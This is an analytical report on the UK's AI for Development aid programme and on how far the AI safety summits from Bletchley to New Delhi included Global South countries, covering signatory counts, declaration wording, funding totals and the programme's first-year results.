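# The UK's AI for Development programme and the global AI safety summits

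## The charge against the Bletchley summit and the programme announced there

AI for Development (AI4D) is a joint aid programme of Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), and a Canadian public research funder, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It funds AI research, policy work and applications, first in Africa and later also in Asia. The UK announced an £80 million collaboration around it on 1 November 2023, the opening day of the first AI Safety Summit. The summit brought ministers, company executives and researchers to Bletchley Park in England. Further summits followed in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

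Critics of the Bletchley summit said that it left out most of the Global South (loosely, Africa, Latin America and developing Asia) and defined AI safety too narrowly. At the same event, the UK offered African countries money for AI. How that offer relates to the criticism depends largely on whether "inclusion" means participation or benefit-sharing, since a country can have one without the other. Participation means being invited, speaking, signing, and helping to decide what a summit discusses. Benefit-sharing means getting help to gain from AI, through money, skills, data or computing power.

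### What the UK set out to discuss

The summit was about frontier AI, which the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It identified two dangers. The first was misuse, such as someone using a model to help mount a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions.

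The UK government had published five objectives for the meeting on 4 September 2023:

1. a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act
2. a process for continuing international collaboration on frontier AI safety
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
4. areas for joint safety research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
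5. a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

Four of these concern risk and its management. Only the fifth concerns benefits, and AI4D later found its place there.

Officials did not deny that AI could also spread misinformation, entrench discrimination or automate jobs on a mass scale. They argued that the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already handling those problems. This division of labour was reasonable enough, but it left harms that many poorer countries already faced to forums where most of those countries had no seat. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which Sumaya Nur Adan wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI before the summit, listed the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership among the forums that excluded nearly all of the Global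 South.

### The guest list

The UK planned for around 100 participants and received about 150. The government said it wanted a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society representatives who had "already done thinking in this area". Sebastián Lehuedé, a University of Cambridge researcher who wrote about the summit on a London School of Economics blog that week, concluded from this statement that representation had never been a goal. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, attributed the limited numbers to the small venue, Verdict reported. Little more than a week before the summit, the government had still not published a list of attendees (UKTN, 2023).

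Late invitations are harder on guests who need a visa. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, wrote in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) that participants from outside government were told they had a place a month or less before the meeting. A UK visa took three weeks on average worldwide. A researcher in Nairobi who heard four weeks ahead had about a week to spare, and still had to find money for the fare. Hall and Ray partly blamed this process for a guest list heavy with European and US research institutions, many of which received money from large technology companies.

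They also gave the UK credit, which other critics seldom did. They called the summit remarkable for including low- and middle-income governments, such as those of Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Their complaint was that it left out everyone else from those countries. ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI's Social Harms*, by contrast, described developing countries as largely left out. Both descriptions can be true, since the few governments that attended were a small fraction of the Global South.

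Adan argued against small meetings, but first set out the serious case for them. Fewer parties reach agreement faster. A few countries host nearly all the leading developers, so rules that bind those countries cover most of the risk for now. Others can copy a good agreement later, as many did with the EU's data protection law. Adan responded that AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and that the whole world bears the risk if a single country fails to stop the publication of software that helps people design biological weapons. Governments shut out at the start may also distrust agreements they are later asked to sign, and Adan cited two failed treaties, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, as warnings. They may join a rival coalition instead. Adan added that people in these countries have expertise that the leading AI countries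 lack, and that it is wrong to decide matters of global importance without most of the world. All of these arguments except the last, which is about fairness, should have mattered even to a government that cared only about frontier risk.

Complaints about invitations also concerned groups within the UK. In the Commons debate that followed, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Scottish National Party MPs protested that the UK had excluded the devolved governments, and a Labour MP asked why it had excluded the creative industries. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, answered that a two-day strategic conversation could not include everyone.

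### The choice of risks

The best-known attack came on 30 October, two days before the opening, when more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, all British, had coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published long extracts in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories objected to both the guest list and the agenda. They called the summit a closed-door event, preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems whose makers were now trying to shape the rules. They wanted governments to deal with harms that people already suffered, such as dismissal by an algorithm, a loan refused because of a postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing.

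The letter had international backing. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'*, one signatory, the International Trade Union Confederation, represents 191 million workers in 167 countries and territories. But the published extracts refer to workers and affected communities "in the UK and across the world", without treating poorer countries as a separate case. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of the excluded Global South's views than its fame suggests, although people often cite it as speaking for those countries.

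Lehuedé made the Global South's case much more directly. He described residents of Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago in Chile, fighting a Google data centre that they expected to draw 169 litres of water a second during a severe drought. In Kenya, workers labelled training data for less than two dollars an hour and had to look at disturbing material. Lithium mining for devices was drying out indigenous lands in South America. The agenda didn't cover these harms because they don't count as misuse or loss of control. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings Institution fellow who attended, also told a reporter for Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out what AI does to data labellers.

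Okolo was also one of twelve signatories, both organisations and individuals, of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which civil society participants released on 1 November. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws, require transparency and testing, and keep research independent of the companies under study. They conceded that they were "a limited few" and asked for more voices from outside the Global North. At an event in London that week, Linda Bonyo, founder of the Kenya-based Lawyers Hub, said that AI's uses and harms differ greatly between India, Brazil and African countries, as Context reported. There is no single "Global South view" that a few invitations could have put on the agenda.

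Sunak's defence, according to Computer Weekly, was that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over at present but would have extremely serious consequences if it came about. That is a good reason to hold a meeting on existential risk, but a weaker one for calling it a global summit on AI safety, since the government's own introduction defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating many kinds of harm from AI. Participants raised current harms anyway. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the official account of the discussions, records that they wanted governments to tackle these harms with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier.

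### The programme appears

James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, introduced AI4D in New York on 18 September 2023, at an event on AI during the UN General Assembly. Computer Weekly's *UK wants international collaboration on AI for development* described a programme, created with the IDRC, to raise skills, innovation and computing power in Africa, with the hope of extending it to other developing countries. The government already planned to launch it formally at Bletchley. The IDRC's president, Julie Delahanty, said the programme would build on existing partnerships.

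The next day, Donelan's department listed the summit's five objectives in its *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023) but did not mention AI4D. The programme belonged to the foreign ministry and the summit plans to the science ministry. In September, the programme and the summit plans had little visible connection beyond their timing.

By 1 November the scheme had more backers and a price. In the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), the FCDO announced an £80 million ($100 million) collaboration with Canada, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation, the United States and partners in Africa. The UK's own share was £38 million. Over five years the partners would pay for postgraduate training, for models built on African data and for work on AI governance. The UK gave its programme five goals:

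- bring the benefits of AI to the 700 million people who speak 46 African languages
- make at least five African countries influential in the worldwide conversation on AI, including on its use for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030
- create or enlarge at least eight responsible AI research labs at African universities
- help at least ten countries write sound regulation for responsible, equitable and safe AI
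- lower the barriers that African innovators face, together with the private sector

Most of this is benefit-sharing. The exception is the goal of making five countries influential in the worldwide conversation about AI. Such influence is a form of participation, so this was the only part of the programme that touched on the first half of the critics' charge. But the promise was narrow. When the FCDO explained what a "bigger voice" for sub-Saharan countries meant, it referred to using AI for the development goals and did not mention decisions about frontier models. None of the five goals concerned places at later summits.

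African ministers welcomed the programme mainly as economic policy. Paula Ingabire of Rwanda said it would help African countries become producers as well as consumers in the AI revolution. Google and Microsoft also welcomed it, and Microsoft said it looked forward to being an active partner. Anyone who had signed the open letter because they thought large technology companies were too close to the summit could have made the same objection to the programme.

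The UK's own reporting placed AI4D among the benefits of AI. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed the £80 million under Objective 5, straight after noting that many participants said AI must be accessible to be inclusive. It did not list the money under the objectives on risk, international collaboration or safety research. In a later passage on inclusivity, officials recorded a concern that developing countries may lack the technology to design and build AI, though its deployment will still affect them heavily. Two sentences later, they named AI4D as an example of "AI for Good".

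The programme addresses one part of that concern better than the other. University labs, training and computing power directly address a lack of means. A country's exposure to systems that companies build elsewhere is harder to address with a grant. Good domestic regulation helps, and AI4D promised to support it, but a regulator in Kigali has limited power over how a company in California trains and tests a model. The Bletchley participants were discussing that kind of testing under other summit objectives.

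Donelan reported to Parliament twice on 9 November. She did not mention AI4D in her oral statement, and no MP asked about it. In her written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), she listed it last under Objective 5, after domestic spending of £100 million for AI in the life sciences, £32 million for the UK Biobank and £118 million for AI skills.

### The question of motive

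No minister gave answering the critics as a reason for the announcement, either in the launches or in the statements to Parliament. The open letter cannot have prompted the programme, because Cleverly presented it exactly six weeks before the letter appeared, and the plan to launch it at Bletchley was public by then.

Some pressure did come earlier. In *The governance of artificial intelligence*, an interim report published on 31 August 2023, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the summit and, as Wired-Gov reported, urged the government to invite "as wide a range of countries as possible". Donelan also met civil society groups at a roundtable around the same time. So ministers may well have heard the complaint about invitations before 18 September. But the committee wanted the government to invite more countries, which an aid programme does not do, and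 eighteen days is very little time to design such a programme with a foreign partner.

Development policy explains the timing better. The UK government's *UK to announce action to help achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals* shows that the UK had framed its whole week at the General Assembly around those goals, and Cleverly's appeal to other donors used the same terms. Objective 5, public since 4 September, gave the FCDO an obvious slot at Bletchley. Most likely, the FCDO had a programme to launch and the government used the summit to announce it.

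A weaker claim is still possible. Between September and November, as criticism of the summit grew louder, a programme with one named partner became an £80 million collaboration with several. Officials may have been glad to have an example of inclusion to point to, and may have pushed for a bigger figure or a more prominent announcement for that reason, but nothing they published confirms this. Six months later, the London think tank Chatham House said only that the UK had "coupled" its work on safety with a focus on benefits for poorer countries, and did not say why (*The Seoul AI summit should put local capacity at the heart*, 2024).

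## Which Global South countries took part, and what the declarations promised them

Each summit ended with a joint text naming the governments that supported it. These lists are useful but imperfect evidence for checking the critics' complaint about participation, because a government can attend without signing, or sign a text it did nothing to shape. The result also depends on which countries count as the Global South.

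### The count at Bletchley

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. If the Global South is loosely defined as Africa, Latin America and developing Asia, it accounts for nine of the 28: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa; Brazil and Chile in Latin America; and China, India, Indonesia and the Philippines in Asia.

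Official lists produce different counts. The G77, the bloc in which developing countries negotiate at the UN, has 134 members. Twelve of them were at Bletchley: the nine above plus Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. (The bloc counts China as a member, though China doesn't consider itself one.) But Singapore and the Emirates are richer than most of Europe, and few people who worry about exclusion from AI are thinking of them.

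Ten of the 28 countries at Bletchley in November 2023 had low or middle incomes under the World Bank's classification, which is based on national income per person. This measure excludes Chile, Singapore and the two Gulf states, but it includes Türkiye and Ukraine, which hardly anyone places in the Global South. Rwanda was the only country at Bletchley among the 46 then on the UN's list of least developed countries, which takes account of health, education and economic vulnerability as well as income.

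The Global South's share of the signatories was therefore anywhere from 4% to 43%, depending on the definition. Developing countries made up two-fifths of the signatories, but 45 of the 46 least developed countries were missing. Ministers preferred to cite population, and in May 2024 Saqib Bhatti, a junior science minister, told the Commons that the Bletchley signatories represented most of the world's population (Parallel Parliament, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). He was right, largely because China and India had signed.

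The imbalance was much greater outside government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 46 academic and civil society organisations as confirmed attendees. One is African, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and one is Latin American, the National University of Córdoba. This supports Hall and Ray's complaint that the UK had invited some poorer countries' governments but hardly anyone else from those countries.

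### Seoul and Paris

The table below applies the same lists to all the summit texts, with each country's status at the time. The G77 column includes China. It leaves out Mexico, which won approval in 2023 to rejoin the bloc but is not yet on the official membership list.

| Text | Countries | African | G77 | Low or middle income | Least developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
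| Seoul leaders' declaration (2024) | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | 27 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Paris statement (2025) | 58 | 7 | 17 | 18 | 4 |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 90 | 12 | 42 | about 40 | 10 |

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, which produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. Both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. All ten countries were rich, and Singapore was the only G77 member. The next day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia, agreed a longer statement.

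The split matters because the smaller, richer group of governments launched the most practical work on frontier AI to come out of Seoul. Their leaders annexed to their declaration a plan for a network of public institutes that would share information about models and develop ways to test them. Kenya joined the network, though, when it first met that November.

Brazil, China and Ireland signed the declaration at Bletchley but not the ministerial statement at Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only at Seoul. Bhatti told the Commons that "the same countries came together again" in Seoul, which may be true of attendance but is not true of the signatories.

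The Paris summit in February 2025 was much bigger. France hosted it with India as co-chair, the first formal leadership role for a Global South country in the series. The statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), describes participants from over 100 countries and lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action later counted 61 countries. The statement's list includes seven African countries, among them South Africa, Senegal and Morocco. But the G77's share fell from 43% at Bletchley to 29% because many smaller European countries also signed.

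Many of those present probably had little chance to change the text. The Council of the European Union's note *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that officials were already seeking member states' approval on 4 February, six days before the summit opened.

Neither the US nor the UK signed the Paris declaration, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security, HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported.

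Neither statement included an objection to the passages on developing countries. The UK also joined a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI in Paris, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*. Even so, and despite its AI4D programme, the UK did not sign the Paris statement, the first summit text to make reducing digital divides a headline priority. A year later it signed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer about global governance, so the complaint about clarity is unlikely to fully explain why it did not sign in Paris.

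### New Delhi as a test

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the February 2026 summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. If the host's location determines who is heard, the New Delhi summit should have been very different from the one at Bletchley.

Early reports often gave the number of endorsing countries as 88, but that figure included international organisations (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave the breakdown as 86 countries and two organisations. More countries then joined, and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

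Of those 90 countries, 42 (47%) belong to the G77. This is the highest share of any summit text, but only slightly above Bletchley's. Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank, put the Global South's share at 75% and the Global North's at 35%, which adds up to 110%. Adding every other low- or middle-income signatory to the G77 members, including Albania and Ukraine, brings the total to only 50 of 90. But the number of countries rose a great deal, which matters more than the percentage to a government that had never taken part in the series.

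Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria and South Africa had both signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, counted 11 African endorsements. She took the low number as a sign that the organisers had consulted Africans too little or that the agenda did not match African priorities. Either is possible, but she also mentioned African governments' tight budgets for policy meetings and their weak coordination with companies and civil society, which could keep the number down whatever the host did.

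She reports that only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She found African voices largely absent from the high-level sessions. Rwanda had more of a say than most because it co-chaired the working group on human capital, one of several that prepared the summit's outcomes.

Civil society's experience was also mixed. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) compares the 600,000 participants recorded in New Delhi with over 1,000 in Paris. It also reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed New Delhi's move away from the invitation-only format of the earlier summits. But she pointed out that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, and that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the chief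 executives of large technology companies attended.

Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, describe the same exclusion on the day of the Indian prime minister's speech. They credit India for working groups, accredited events before the summit and civil society sessions in the official programme, but object that none of this had much connection to the governments' decisions. They find the same gap at earlier summits. Few civil society groups got into Bletchley, and in Paris they had places on a steering committee but restricted access to the main summit.

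The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, was far more positive. In a policy brief, it praised New Delhi for putting the Global South's concerns at the centre of the discussion and for letting a wide range of people put their views to leaders. The two assessments are compatible, because the South Centre mostly judged the agenda and openness of the event, while Hickok and colleagues asked who controlled the outcome. India changed the summit's agenda and let more people take part, but there is much less evidence that it changed who made the decisions.

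Even those gains may not last. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Alanoca and Okolo expect visas and the cost of one of the world's most expensive cities to keep people away, and want the organisers to support those who most need help. Hickok and colleagues also fear a drop in participation from poorer countries, because the summits have no permanent secretariat or agreed way to choose hosts, which leaves civil society groups little time to plan or raise money. Switzerland's role, for example, was only confirmed in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but as of April 2026 nobody had confirmed this.

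### What the texts promised

The Bletchley Declaration calls for AI to serve everyone "in an inclusive manner in our countries and globally". It notes the importance of bridging the digital divide and welcomes "development-orientated approaches and policies" that could help developing countries build AI capacity. It does not commit its signatories to adopting such policies or say who should pay for them.

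The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration limited their agenda for action to frontier risk. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to manage them. They also resolved to broaden their cooperation on those risks "with further countries". For governments not at the summit, this was the most valuable sentence in the declaration, because it concerned participation in the frontier discussion itself. But it came with no timetable, and the Seoul ministerial statement had one fewer signatory than the Bletchley Declaration.

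In Seoul, inclusivity became one of three official priorities, alongside safety and innovation. The leaders promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about AI governance, and called for cooperation to bridge divides between and within countries. The ministers gave inclusivity a section of its own, with three clauses:

- The benefits of AI should be shared equitably, including with vulnerable groups.
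- Governments are committed to promoting AI education and digital literacy, and see a need for more joint research and talent development with developing countries.
- Governments seek to encourage developing countries to take part in efforts and discussions aimed at the Sustainable Development Goals.

Like AI4D's promise of a "bigger voice" for African countries, the third clause's invitation to developing countries covers only discussions about development. The section on safety, where ministers discussed when a model's risks would be severe enough to need special safeguards, contains no such invitation, although the ministers do recognise there that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

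The ministers also came closest to setting a deadline on safety, where they hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the Paris summit. They set no date for any of the inclusivity clauses. When Bhatti summarised the innovation and inclusivity discussions for the Commons, he mentioned small businesses, start-ups, academia and global challenges such as climate change, but not developing countries.

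The Paris statement gives development much more prominence. Its first priority is "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides", and it stresses an urgent need to help developing countries build AI capacity. It also acknowledges the African Union's AI strategy and mentions an upcoming summit in Kigali. Unlike the earlier texts, it describes a specific way to provide this help, a platform for public interest AI that would support work on data, computing power, skills and finance. Research ICT Africa reported a $400 million investment in the related Current AI initiative. That money came from the initiative's backers, and signing the statement did not oblige any country to contribute. The EU Council's note classed the statement as a non-binding instrument.

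In the Paris text, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel at the UN, and the General Assembly set the terms for both that August. Any UN member can take part in the Dialogue without an invitation from a summit host.

India's text is largely about access to AI. The signatories recognised the importance of making AI resources affordable so that "all countries" can develop and use them, and the seven themes include skills, science and social empowerment. Yet the text does not contain the phrases "developing countries", "digital divide" or "Global South", or the word "inclusive". The Bletchley Declaration had a much narrower agenda but was more explicit about whom the help was for. India may have needed broad wording to get the US, China, Russia and 87 other countries to endorse its text.

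The declaration's wording is also weak. The signatories "take note of" a charter on spreading AI resources and a collection of successful AI uses that others can copy, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Research ICT Africa called the governance commitments "minimal and operationally thin", and Hickok and colleagues pointed out that the declaration has no mechanism to track whether anyone carries them out. In New Delhi, the UN Secretary-General called for a $3 billion fund to build skills, data and computing power in developing countries, as the South Centre recounts, but the declaration does not mention it.

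No text from the four summits obliged a signatory to pay for AI in poorer countries or reserved places for those countries at later meetings. Diplomatic declarations seldom include such terms, but without them, the growing amount of text about inclusion is poor evidence of growing commitment.

### Seats on the expert panel

Bletchley did give some Global South countries a lasting role in one project, the international scientific report on advanced AI now called the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the summit backed the report, and countries nominate experts to its advisory panel. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, the panel covers the 30 nations that the UK had invited to Bletchley, plus the UN, the OECD and the EU, so countries that the UK left out in 2023 had no nominee two years later.

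On the loose definition, ten of the 30 countries are in the Global South: Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. Kenya nominated an official from its information ministry, Nigeria a minister's technical adviser, and Rwanda the head of its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Brazil, Chile, China and India chose academics. The Philippines had not yet filled its seat. In the second edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the same 30 countries except the United States.

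Panel members gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, and the writing team had full discretion over the content. None of the lead writers, chapter leads or core writers listed an affiliation in Africa, Latin America or developing Asia. However, the senior advisers included professors from Brazil and Chile, and the reviewers included the African Centre for Technology Studies. The rules published by the UK government (2024) allow the report to record dissenting views. This influence is modest, but it concerns frontier AI itself, unlike almost all of the summits' promises to developing countries.

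The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from frontier AI. It still covered labour market effects. The omitted topics include some of the harms that Lehuedé and others had wanted the Bletchley summit to discuss. Bengio, who chairs the report, argued that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN scientific panel.

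Officials had also defended the Bletchley agenda by pointing to other forums, but the UN panel is far more open to poorer countries than the ones they cited in 2023. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, they include nationals of at least eight African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Some appointees came from the research network that AI4D supports (AI4D, 2026).

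## What the programme paid for, and how it was used at later summits

AI4D's research partners hold three of the seats on the UN panel, according to IDRC (2026), but the General Assembly made the appointments, not AI4D. AI4D provided grants, and their published totals are hard to reconcile.

### The sums

The totals differ mainly because they cover different donors and regions.

| Figure | Date | What it covers |
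|---|---|---|
| £80 million | November 2023 | All partners, including Canada, the Gates Foundation and the US |
| £38 million | November 2023 | The UK's share of that sum |
| £58 million | February 2026 | The UK's share plus £20 million for Asia |
| £53 million | April 2025 | FCDO money in the programme that IDRC manages |
| £63.6 million | April 2025 | The same programme, including IDRC's own £10.6 million |

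Sunak announced the £20 million for Asia at the G7 summit in Puglia, Italy, in June 2024, according to the UK government's *Funding commitments show UK as force for global good* (2024). The UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026), a press release for the New Delhi summit, gives the new total, saying that the UK "has contributed" £58 million. "Has promised" would have been more accurate. The programme's first annual review, FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), reports that the programme had disbursed about £6.5 million by April 2025, one year into its five-year term. That was 12% of the FCDO's £53 million. A slow start is normal while a funder sets up grants, but the FCDO would have to average almost £12 million a year to spend the rest by March 2029.

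The FCDO doesn't explain why the review's figure is £5 million lower than the ministers', but a few million of the original £38 million was probably for work outside its partnership with IDRC. According to IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development* (2023), the partnership was worth nearly CAD70 million, of which IDRC would pay CAD11.2 million. That left less than CAD59 million for the UK to pay, or about £35 million at the exchange rate of the time.

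Some press reports have put AI4D at more than £100 million, which is too high for either the UK's share or the joint programme with Canada. The figure may come from the Puglia press release, which said that new UK aid "could exceed £100m", but that total also included £57 million for a climate programme and up to £35 million for green infrastructure in Africa. Alternatively, the reports may have confused currencies. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, the group of donors that coordinates spending in this field, advertises a commitment of more than 100 million US dollars. IDRC's *Addressing the global AI challenge* (2025) values the partnership with the FCDO at CAD110 million, roughly the £63.6 million in the table.

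### What the aid cuts changed

The US was one of the partners behind the £80 million, and its aid agency, USAID, belonged to the Funders Collaborative. By February 2025, after the agency's sudden dismantling, *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) described USAID as a former member. USAID had agreed to help pay for a project to give African researchers computing power. The 2023 announcement gave no separate figure for the US, so the size of the loss is unknown. The Collaborative now includes the German, Japanese and Swedish aid authorities and the charity Community Jameel, as well as the FCDO, IDRC and the Gates Foundation.

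The UK then cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. In *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, Vota (2026) found only one line for digital work in the FCDO's spending plans, £70 million over three years for a directorate called Global Tech. Vota could not confirm that this line includes AI4D, but if it does, AI4D will take up about half of the money. The UK has not announced a cut to AI4D.

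Cuts to other UK aid could still harm the programme indirectly. According to Vota, the FCDO's bilateral aid to Africa is down 56% from its 2024/25 level, and AI4D's partners also rely on money from the FCDO's country offices. The office in Ghana, for example, separately funds policy work by the head of AI4D's lab there.

Comparing AI4D's budget with that of the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gives some idea of the government's priorities. The government set up the institute in 2023, and in May 2024 Research Professional News (2024) reported that it had £100 million in public funding. The UK had by then promised AI4D £38 million, so the institute had about £2.60 for every pound promised to AI4D. AI4D's expansion in Asia a month later reduced this to about £1.70. These ratios are rough, because AI4D's money covers five years and the institute's may cover a different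 period. The budgets also pay for different work, since the institute tests frontier models and none of the outputs in AI4D's annual review involves such testing.

### Who decides and who does the work

An executive committee of one senior official from the FCDO and one from IDRC governs AI4D. It approves plans and budgets and decides how much risk to accept. A management group of staff from both organisations meets every quarter. IDRC makes grants to universities, research institutes and campaign groups, most of them African, which run the labs, policy hubs and innovation networks. Some grantees pass on smaller grants to local projects.

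AI4D lists "Southern leadership" first among its priorities, and one of its assumptions is that leadership by local institutions produces better results. But no African institution sits on the committee that controls the money, an arrangement that is common in aid. Grantees do have some influence over how the programme runs. For example, a mentoring scheme was restructured after one of them raised problems with it. Even within AI4D, though, African partners share in the benefits more than they participate in decisions.

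The UK also joined an existing programme, AI4D Africa, which IDRC and Sweden's aid agency had started in 2020 with CAD20 million. According to IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development*, this first phase paid for three university labs, supported three policy research hubs and led to nearly 100 local innovations. This earlier work helps explain how the FCDO had something to present by September 2023. It also makes the UK's contribution harder to isolate, because 15 of the 34 projects in the 2025 portfolio came from the first phase.

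### First-year results

The FCDO gave the programme an A+ in the 2025 review. AI4D beat several of its targets. Policymakers took part in its research 66 times, against a target of 20, and the programme supported 19 graduate students rather than the planned 10.

Other results match their targets suspiciously well. AI4D informed 11 policies, trained 85 researchers and innovators in inclusion, and reached 1,100 beneficiaries, in each case exactly the target. The FCDO says the beneficiary figures match because it set no real targets for outcomes in the first year and used that year's results as baselines. The programme therefore could not have missed that target. Those 1,100 people had used tools from the first phase, mostly chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. The FCDO had not yet published the framework that set out its targets, so outsiders could not check when it had chosen them.

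The programme's own lead and manager at the FCDO wrote the review, and another member of their team checked it. Outside scrutiny of UK aid is also weakening. The official watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), has had 40% less money for its programme of work since April 2026, according to ICAI's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026). A second annual review of AI4D was due in April 2026, but it does not appear to be public.

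The five goals the UK announced at Bletchley are a harder test of the programme than its first-year targets, because the FCDO could not change them afterwards.

The UK promised to create or enlarge at least eight labs. The review's headline figure is 12 labs in 11 countries, but IDRC funds the labs in Mali and Burkina Faso without UK money, and those in Nigeria and Ethiopia had not yet opened. The remaining eight were just enough for the UK to meet this goal within a year.

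The programme aimed to help at least ten countries write sound regulation. AI4D's grantees helped draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. This is substantial for a small programme. But a strategy mostly sets out what a government intends to do and seldom binds companies, so the work in these six countries only partly meets the goal.

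The UK wanted to bring the benefits of AI to 700 million speakers of 46 African languages. By April 2025, AI4D had produced one language dataset, which contained recordings of people in Ghana reading English in different accents. The main work on African languages started later.

The programme aimed to work with the private sector to lower barriers to innovators. It counted £950,000 in extra funding for the innovations it supports. The FCDO's main example, a grant of about €1 million from the French embassy to the lab in Ghana, was useful but came from another government rather than the private sector.

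Ministers have described the results much more generously. In May 2026, *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference* (Chapman, 2026) credited a chatbot from Jacaranda Health, one of AI4D's partners, with helping millions of women in Kenya to manage the risks of pregnancy. Jacaranda may well reach that many, but its system had already grown to a large scale during the first phase, before the UK joined, and the FCDO used it as the baseline for counting later successes. UK money therefore can't account for most of those women.

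### The missing measure of influence

No indicator in the review measures the remaining Bletchley goal, which was influence for African countries in the worldwide conversation on AI.

AI4D measures its policy work mainly by how many African and Asian countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index, whose first edition in 2024 covered 138 countries, rates how each country handles AI at home, so a government could raise its score without gaining any say in decisions abroad. AI4D also helps fund the index, which means it is partly paying for the measure used to assess it. The FCDO expected to report the first results in its 2026/27 review.

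Another indicator comes closer to measuring influence by counting how often others seek out African institutions for their expertise. This happened 67 times in the first year, against a target of 20. But the indicator gives a citation by an African ministry the same weight as advice to a global body, and neither shows that anyone acted on the advice. The three AI4D partners on the UN panel are better evidence of influence, though their presence doesn't show that their governments gained any.

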